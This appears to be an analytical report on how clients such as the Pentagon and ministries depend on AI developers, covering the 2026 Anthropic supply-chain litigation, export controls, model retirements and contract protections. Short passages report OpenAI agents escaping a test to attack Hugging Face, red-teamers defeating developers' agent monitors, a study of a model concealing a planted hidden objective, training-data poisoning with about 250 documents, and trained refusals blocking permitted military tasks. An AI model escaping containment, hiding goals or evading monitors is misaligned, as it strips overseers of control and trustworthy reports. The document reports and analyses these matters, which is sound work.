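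Before a new version goes into service, the cloud companies and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate its behaviour. The testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, and does not run or supervise the testing. The Pentagon therefore has firmer control over updates than the GOV.UK team, whose pinned version AWS could retire.

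Because the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, Anthropic could have objected or gone to court once it learned of a breach. It could also have declined to supply the next model, but the one it had already delivered would have kept working.

### What the training had already fixed

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, adds safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and requires users to accept a usage policy. For Claude Gov, the only safeguard was a risk score that Anthropic couldn't see, and the contract took the place of the usage policy. The trained values are part of the weights, so they stay with the model wherever it is deployed.

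A model applies the refusals it learned in training to prompts that nobody anticipated, so a choice Anthropic made months before delivery can block a task in an operation the company knows nothing about. But Anthropic can't lift such a refusal remotely. Michael objected to having to call the company for permission during an emergency, but a call could only have waived a term of the contract. If the model itself had refused, somebody would have had to reword the request, use another model or train a new version.

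A model's training also may not match the contract. The model responds to the text it receives and usually has no information about the contract, so it may refuse a task the contract allows or carry out one the contract forbids. A client that has negotiated the right to use a model for some purpose still has to check that the model will do the job.

In the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the ordinary commercial model refused staff requests because of its training or a filter. Both courts considered the incident and drew opposite conclusions from it.

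### Two designations under two laws

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes on 3 March 2026. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, when it feared that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

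The older law also requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must then explain to Congress which measures he considered.

The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, describes as rarely used. It covers the risk that "any person" may commit acts similar to those in the older law, but it uses "manipulate" where the older law ends its list with "subvert". The newer word could cover more than an adversary's acts, because any developer could be said to manipulate a model's design when it trains the model.

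According to Lawfare, FASCSA lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of being notified. Anthropic did so on 9 March and sued in California the same day over the older law, the President's order to all agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic told the appeals court that it was contradictory to demand up to six more months of Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it. Keeping Claude for those months would have been a considerable risk if Pentagon officials had expected Anthropic to sabotage an operation. But removing it suddenly would also have been risky, so the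 delay is only modest evidence that they did not expect sabotage.

### The California ruling

The government's case changed. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Judge Lin concluded that the lawyers had conceded the original claim was unfounded.

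The government's lawyers now argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by hiding a harmful change in it. At a hearing on 30 July they described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version on the situations it will face and decides when to install it. The government had produced no evidence that these tests would miss a harmful change. It had audited the Claude software it already used, but did not claim to have found any tampering.

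The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company had criticised the Pentagon in the press and one of its executives had questioned a particular use of Claude. Lin held that the older law is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She gave the CDC refusals little weight because they involved the commercial model, and nothing suggested that the CDC thought anyone had acted maliciously.

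Lin also concluded that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael wrote that a deal was very close. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The Pentagon had no record of a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the end of February, even though it had vetted the company for 18 months before granting its security clearance.

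The procedure was also faulty. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, and he did so while negotiating with the company. Neither his memo nor Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed less intrusive measures.

Lin's findings about access are strong because nobody disputed them. She ruled against the government on testing because it brought no evidence, which does not prove that the tests would catch every harmful change. She struck down the designation under the older law and blocked both public orders, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

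### The appeals court ruling

In April, an appeals court panel of Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The panel upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

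Writing for the majority, Katsas relied on Anthropic's own admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to withhold functions the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Katsas also cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Since Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov, this fear makes most sense if "shutting down" includes a model's refusal to continue a task.

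According to Steptoe, the majority pointed to two earlier episodes. In one, Claude turned down questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic said that a possible military operation would breach its usage terms. These appear to be the CDC incident and the executive's question, which Lin had also considered. She found that the record did not show what had concerned the executive, and that Anthropic's CEO had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use in question.

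The majority accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions", but held that FASCSA depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law. The two courts could reach opposite results about motive without contradicting each other because they were applying different statutes. They did disagree about why the Pentagon had acted.

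| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count? | Those of "an adversary" | Those of "any person" |
| Access after delivery | None, as the government effectively conceded | The reported reasoning concerns the model's design |
| Training | No riskier than that of other black-box models | Built-in restrictions supported the exclusion |
| Refusals at the CDC | Involved the commercial model and showed no malice | Supported the fear that Claude might refuse during an operation |
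| Updates | The Pentagon tests them and decides when to install them | Anthropic might redesign Claude to withhold functions |
| Bad motive | Required, and not shown | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Prompt, with a fair chance to object |

Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" gives the Pentagon no grounds to exclude it under FASCSA, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Steptoe reports that she would have required malicious intent under FASCSA, as under the older law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic *did* meet the definition of a supply chain risk, but this is probably a mistake,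 since her quoted words support the opposite view.

Henderson's reading has some support in the text. FASCSA's list puts sabotage and maliciously introduced functions before "manipulate", and courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. On that view, "any person" widens the range of culprits but doesn't turn an openly declared restriction into sabotage. The majority can answer that Congress left out the word "adversary" in 2018, presumably for a reason.

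Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. While the ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still buy it. To apply the exclusion broadly, the Pentagon needs to post a formal order in the government's contractor database, which Steptoe notes it had not done by mid-October. The government's appeal against an earlier injunction by Lin was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so a second appeals court may also take up the dispute.

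### Could any purchased model pass?

If building restrictions into a model makes its developer a supply chain risk, nearly every developer of advanced models is one, because the leading ones all train their models to refuse some requests. By that standard, OpenAI should worry the Pentagon more than Anthropic did, because OpenAI also runs live filters that can block a request during an operation. At the oral argument in May, Judge Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), descriptions that fit every large language model.

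The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This is a good argument about hosted models, but Anthropic could not withhold or alter a Claude Gov model it had already delivered. The argument applies better to the next version, which Anthropic could train differently or refuse to supply.

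Most suppliers would pass under a narrower reading of the decision. Formosa Deportiva reports that the majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions together with the unresolved contract dispute. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon can treat an unwanted refusal by OpenAI's model as a fault to correct, though OpenAI could still cite its discretion over the filters. Anthropic wanted to keep two refusals as a contractual right. Distinguishing suppliers this way is sensible, but it makes the contract matter more than the model's training.

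The government had undermined this distinction in California, where it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, regardless of the Pentagon's rights under the contract. Judge Lin pointed out that this argument meant Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. It's hard to see why signing should make OpenAI or Google trustworthy if it would not have done so for Anthropic.

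The narrower reading will probably prevail, if only because the broader one would leave the Pentagon with almost nothing to buy. The majority was right that a model's refusal, for example halfway through an evacuation, does the same damage whatever the developer intended. But that is a stronger reason to test each model on each important task and keep a backup than to exclude all of a company's products, including those not used in operations.

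### How much can acceptance tests show?

Suppose the Pentagon tries a new model on 3,000 prompts typical of one task, and the model refuses none of them. If its true refusal rate were one in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. But if staff then send a million such prompts a month, nearly 1,000 refusals a month would still be compatible with the test. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take around 300,000 clean prompts. Software can send that many and flag most refusals, although experts would still have to judge whether the other answers were any good.

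The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. This is reasonable for translating intercepted messages, but much less so for the first days of a war. Passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model has no deliberately hidden behaviour. Testing also takes time, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release.

A delivered model is easier to test than a hosted one. Because its weights do not change, test results remain valid for that version as long as the client uses it for similar work with the same settings. With a hosted model, the developer could change a filter after the client finished testing. The Pentagon could therefore test Claude Gov more easily than a model that depends on OpenAI's live filters.

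If the Pentagon finds an unwanted refusal in a new version, it can reject that version and keep the old one, ask the developer to retrain the model, or send the task to a competitor's model. If it has the weights and the right to modify them, it can also retrain the model itself, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. An "any lawful use" clause lets officials make a request, but if the model refuses, they will get an answer from it only after the model or its filters are changed. For a client worried about trained refusals, the right to modify the model may matter more than the clause that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over.

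## Who can cut off the supply, and how can a client protect itself?

The developer, the developer's home government, and the client's own superiors can each take a working AI model away from a client. All three did this to users of American models in 2026, with notice ranging from none to six months. A protection that works against one may be useless against another.

### The developer's home government

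On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before providing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

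The letter relied on a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses new. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives text, not the model, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked this power. The military intelligence rule is also an odd basis for the order, because the rule applies to only a few countries and the order covered Canadians.

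The order defined foreigners by nationality, not location, so blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a Canadian working in Boston. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many requests also come through a client's software, which may not identify its users to the developer. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

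Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the warning about Fable 5's safeguards had come from Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud, and from reviewers at the National Security Agency. In the following days, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government.

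On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approval covered a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5's ordinary customers still had to wait. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, probably because it had few users and the government could approve them by name.

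The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The technical fix was a single filter that blocks the technique Amazon's researchers had found, and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic also agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on its releases of current and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which might do little to reassure a foreign client.

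Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platform on 1 July. Anthropic was still working to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Clients that bought Fable through a cloud company therefore waited longer than those that bought it directly.

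Customers had almost no recourse under their contracts. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that existing plans for supplier risk did not cover the suspension, because the law required it and the supplier could not fix it. Anthropic's terms also exclude liability for losses from a suspension. A customer could sue the government instead, as Legion LegalTech did, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. But most lawsuits take far longer than 18 days, and a business whose work had stopped needed another model before a court could rule.

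### The developer

Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, offers its customers models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had already absorbed his AI developer, xAI, when it acquired Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November.

According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, but refused to supply any new models during that time. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke them by distilling OpenAI's models.

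A developer has good reason to want such a clause, since it might otherwise have to supply a competitor. But Cursor's customers had broken no terms and had no say in the sale. An agency that buys through an integrator runs the same risk. It can ask the integrator whether the developer may cancel if the integrator changes owners, and how much notice the developer must give.

In the end Cursor's customers kept their access. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The tool, now called Grok Build, offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, and OpenAI got stronger protections over how its models and their outputs are used. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX also had to pay more.

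Cursor could negotiate calmly because it did not depend heavily on OpenAI. Its chief executive said that OpenAI's models served 5% of its customers, and Anthropic promised more computing for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Developers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor. Windsurf, a competing tool, had less time to prepare. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, when OpenAI was only reported to be considering buying Windsurf, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*.

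Clients lose access to models through ordinary retirement much more often than through disputes, and developers announce retirements in advance. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice for generally available models, while Anthropic gives at least 60 days. On 11 June 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 and o3 would leave its service for software developers on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that requests to these models will then fail, and that fine-tuned versions will stop working on the same day as the model they came from.

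Google handles some retirements differently. From 1 December 2026 it sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The client's software keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost may change. This is convenient for a casual user but risky for a benefits office. The office would notice an error message at once, but it might take weeks to notice that a new model was sorting appeals differently.

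A replacement model can also cost more. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI charges $0.25 per million word fragments of input for GPT-5 mini but $1 for the successor it recommends, and the output price rises from $2 to $5. Another new model, GPT-6 Luna, costs less than GPT-5 mini. A ministry that sorts millions of letters should therefore run its own test questions on Luna before accepting OpenAI's recommendation.

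### The client's own superiors

On 27 February 2026, the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, though Anthropic was still willing to supply it. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, when OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work.

Removing Claude was much slower, and the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to do it, until about 1 September. The deadline suggests that officials expected the technical work to take much longer than signing a new contract, though it doesn't show how long each office took.

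Much of that work is finding where the model is in use. Some Pentagon users got Claude through Palantir's products, so an office might have depended on it without ordering it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide to the June suspension, describes steps that also apply to this kind of removal. Staff have to look for indirect connections, other names for the same model, and fallback rules that send requests to it when another model fails. They also have to check whether the substitute meets the client's rules on data and validation. This review can take weeks, even when the switch itself takes one line of code.

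An agency in this position can't use its contract with the developer to resist the order, because the developer has broken no promise. The agency also can't easily sue its own President. Anthropic did sue, and a judge found the order unlawful in August, but by then the Pentagon's 180 days had almost run out.

### Testing the protections

The table compares six protections against each kind of interruption.

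| Protection | Developer's home government | Developer | Client's superiors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and transition clauses | No, if the order takes effect at once | Yes, until the notice ends | No |
| Escrow of weights | Not for a foreign client in June | Yes, if the contract covers that event | No |
| Step-in rights | No | Partly | No |
| Several suppliers | Yes, unless the order covers them all | Yes | Yes, if the order names one supplier |
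| Held weights, if public | Yes | Yes | Only if the superiors allow that model |
| Replaceable design | Yes, with a substitute ready | Yes, with a substitute ready | Yes, with a permitted substitute ready |

Suppose a British ministry had started using Fable 5 for its casework just before the suspension. Its contract might have promised 90 days' notice of any withdrawal, but Anthropic could not have kept that promise without disobeying the US government. The ministry could still have negotiated a refund, or free use of an older model while its staff adapted. It could also have required Anthropic to nominate the ministry for any exemption, but a nomination would not have helped on 26 June, because the exemption covered a different model and the approved organisations were American.

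A promise from the US government might help more, and *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that states negotiate guarantees of access. But the paper also explains why allies may not rely on such guarantees. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

Under an escrow agreement, the developer deposits the model's weights with an independent agent, who releases them to the client if a specified event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements for source code. The contract should also list the model's retirement and the developer's refusal to supply it as release events, because a developer that retires a model is usually still in business. The deposit should include the model's filters and the software that runs it.

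In June, releasing the weights from the United States to a British ministry would have been an export of the model the order covered. Using an agent in London would hardly have been safer, because the order also covered re-exports and transfers within a country. The department had sent the order only to Anthropic, but a cautious agent would still have waited for legal advice. Even if the agent had released the weights at once, the ministry would have needed suitable accelerators and time to test the installation, and it might have finished just as Anthropic restored the service.

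Escrow therefore suits a permanent loss better than a short one. Developers may refuse it for their strongest models, since every extra copy is another target for thieves. They have less reason to refuse for a model they are about to retire, and a client whose casework rarely changes may be content to run such a model for years.

**Step-in rights** let a client, or a company it chooses, take over a service when the supplier fails to provide it. They are most practical against an integrator. If the integrator that built an agency's casework system collapses, the agency could take over the integrator's contract with the developer and hire another company to maintain the software, provided the developer agreed to this in advance. Taking over from the developer is much harder, because the client would need control of the machines and the weights, and people who know how to run them. In June,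 a foreign ministry that took over from the developer would also have been in charge of a model that no foreigner could lawfully receive without a licence.

**A client can use several suppliers.** A ministry that already used a second developer's model could have moved its casework there on the evening of 12 June. A second supplier would also have protected an American agency in February, because the President's order named only Anthropic. But two American suppliers are subject to the same government. In June the United States also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reports.

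Even a small shared risk can matter more than the suppliers' separate ones. Suppose each supplier has a chance *p* of being unavailable on a given day for reasons of its own, and there is a chance *c* that one government order stops both. The chance of losing both is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*².

If *p* is 1% and there is no shared risk, the client loses both suppliers on only 0.01% of days. If *c* is 0.5%, the figure rises to about 0.51%, or about fifty times as much. These numbers are only illustrative. Adding a third American supplier would barely reduce the second figure, so the ministry would do better to add a model from another country or one it can run itself.

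**Held weights.** A model with public weights on the ministry's own machines would have kept running throughout June, whatever the US government told Anthropic, but such a model may be weaker. In July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them than these results suggest. A cyber-defence team that had to replace Mythos 5 with an open model would still have noticed the difference, though an office summarising letters might not.

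Holding a model's weights doesn't protect a client from its own superiors. If the Pentagon had owned a permanent copy of Claude, the President could still have forbidden staff to use it. American users of Chinese models may soon face a similar ban. Two House committees have proposed barring such models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. Cursor, which had built one of its models on China's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. A client that fine-tunes a public model should therefore consider whether its superiors are likely to tolerate the model's origin for as long as the client expects to use it.

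**Replaceable design.** Wei and Shu list the decisions that an armed force should keep for itself and propose a software design to protect them. A supplier's model analyses the material and returns its answer in a standard format. Software that the client controls assigns each task to a model, applies the client's rules, sends difficult cases to a person and records what happened. Someone with the authority to do so must approve an answer before it is acted on. If the model becomes unavailable, another can take its place, because the rules, records and approval steps remain with the client.

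For the ministry, this might mean keeping its rules for urgent cases in its own software instead of in a long prompt written for Fable 5. On 12 June it could then have changed one setting to send its casework to Claude Opus 4.8, which was still available. Clients whose systems automatically adopted the newest Claude model were more exposed than those that had pinned an older one.

Wei and Shu also want each system to have a reduced mode for when no suitable model is available. The ministry might let a weaker model sort letters by subject while staff decide the urgent cases. Stopping the system entirely may be safer than running it without checks, but incoming letters would still need to be handled.

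Wei and Shu have not tested the proposed design. It can preserve the client's procedures but not an ability that only the lost model had. If an integrator builds and runs the controlling software, the client also moves part of its dependence from the developer to the integrator. A substitute is ready only if somebody has tested it recently. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. The ministry could find out by switching off its main model for a day, without warning the staff who use it, and counting the cases they complete.

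## How much say does a client get over the developer?

A client with a backup ready can survive the loss of its model, but the developer still decides what to build next and how. A contract can specify a product, such as a model that correctly answers 95% of a ministry's test questions on tax in Welsh. Directing the people who make the model takes much more control. The ministry would need the power to tell the developer to hire Welsh speakers, keep a team on the language until spring and postpone something else. An employer can give such orders and change them every week, but a client has to negotiate each one, and the developer can refuse.

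### What a buyer normally cannot decide

Research priorities probably matter most, because they determine what later models will be good at. A developer that earns more from programmers than from benefits offices will devote more of its research to what programmers need. The client doesn't choose the researchers either. The AI commentator Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. A client that valued their work had no right to make OpenAI keep them.

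An ordinary purchase also gives a client no control over the developer's internal security or its use of unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts over 17,000 separate actions in one weekend. It points out that OpenAI's staff decided how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume afterwards.

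The developer can also sell to the client's competitors, and its owners can sell the company. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel when Cursor changed hands, but few clients have a similar right when the developer is sold.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has come closer than any other client to buying a say in a leading developer. It invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and sold OpenAI's models through Azure. Yet when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had no right to reinstate him, but it could credibly offer to hire the people OpenAI's value depended on.

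On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms as OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft's stake was 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, so the stake gives Microsoft a large share of the profits but not control.

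The agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, could end earlier. According to Lockwood's summary of the terms, the research rights would end in 2030 or when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, whichever came first.

Under the original agreement, OpenAI's board could declare on its own judgement that the company had built AGI, and so cut off its largest client, Microsoft, from the technology. The companies defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any such claim. Even a verified claim would have ended only the research rights, exclusivity and revenue sharing, and Microsoft would have kept its licence for the models.

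The agreement also gave OpenAI some say over Microsoft's research. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached, the models had to stay within computing limits, which OpenAI described as far above what the leading models of the time had needed. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could also offer its models to US national security clients on any cloud.

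Six months later the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon prompted the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft had considered suing over the plan, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, including models made after AGI | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
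| Research methods | Until verified AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI winds down transfers, except those Microsoft needs to sell products |
| Sale through other clouds | Restricted until AGI, with exceptions | Allowed, but products launch on Azure first |
| Effect of AGI | Ends several rights once the panel verifies it | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until verified AGI | A share until 2030, with a cap |
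| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models | None |

The Decoder reports that Microsoft's non-exclusive licence runs through 2032, which is more likely than the Irish Times's "after 2032" because it matches the October agreement. The April agreement had already ended Microsoft's exclusivity when *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) presented the loss as news in July.

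A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft got dependable access to finished models, but lost most of its insight into how OpenAI makes them and its control over where OpenAI sells them. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was building its own frontier models by June 2026. Microsoft can direct that work because it employs the people who do it.

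### Why testing the finished model is not enough

A client may need a say over the developer because acceptance tests on the finished model can easily miss behaviour that appears only in special circumstances, whether somebody planted it or the model picked it up by accident. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a phrase found in one in ten million ordinary prompts, a test with 300,000 ordinary prompts has about a 3% chance of including that phrase. Someone who had watched the training might know what to test for.

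In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much this kind of knowledge helps. They trained a model to please the scoring system used in its training, even where that system was wrong, and to avoid admitting this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a client with hosted access can, and failed. One failure is weak evidence, and the researchers had planted the goal themselves, but the result suggests that a client with only a finished model is at a disadvantage.

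The developer may not know about a planted behaviour either. In another 2025 study, Souly, Rando and colleagues added documents to the training text of small models so that a certain phrase would make the models produce nonsense. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The study did not test more dangerous behaviour or models as large as today's best. Still, a developer that collects text from the internet could take in 250 bad documents without noticing. An outside reviewer would therefore need to know where the training text came from and how the developer had filtered it.

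Testing also becomes less accurate as systems grow more complex. Anka Reuel of Stanford University says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more when evaluators test groups of agents instead of single models.

Some weaknesses lie outside the model. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, published an account of a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* reports that both exercises found several new vulnerabilities. Testing a delivered model could not have revealed these, because the monitoring systems stay with the developer.

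### Legal ways to reach into the developer

An ordinary **audit right** lets a client check the developer's invoices, security and handling of the client's data. The client could ask to extend the right to training records, but the developer would probably object that these contain trade secrets. The client would also need specialists to interpret the records. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). A client that negotiates an audit right should ask for all three, because documents alone seldom explain why staff made a decision.

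**Security clearances** give a government more influence over staff and owners. A cleared American company must follow federal rules for protecting classified information, accept inspections and report changes in its ownership and key managers. The government can deny an unsuitable person access to classified information, but it can't use the clearance to choose the developer's research or stop it from selling to others.

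A **change-of-control clause** could give the client notice if the developer is sold, the right to leave with a refund, and possibly the right to keep a copy of the model for two years. These terms protect the client from the new owner but don't let the client block the sale. A government can sometimes block a foreign buyer under its investment laws, whether or not it is a client.

A **golden share** gives its holder a veto over particular decisions, however little of the company it owns. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The government can use the share to stop US Steel from moving its headquarters or transferring production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let its holder block a foreign takeover or the export of model weights. But the holder couldn't use a veto to make the company research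 Welsh or hire more safety staff. A government that was also a client might be tempted to use its veto to win a dispute over price or permitted uses.

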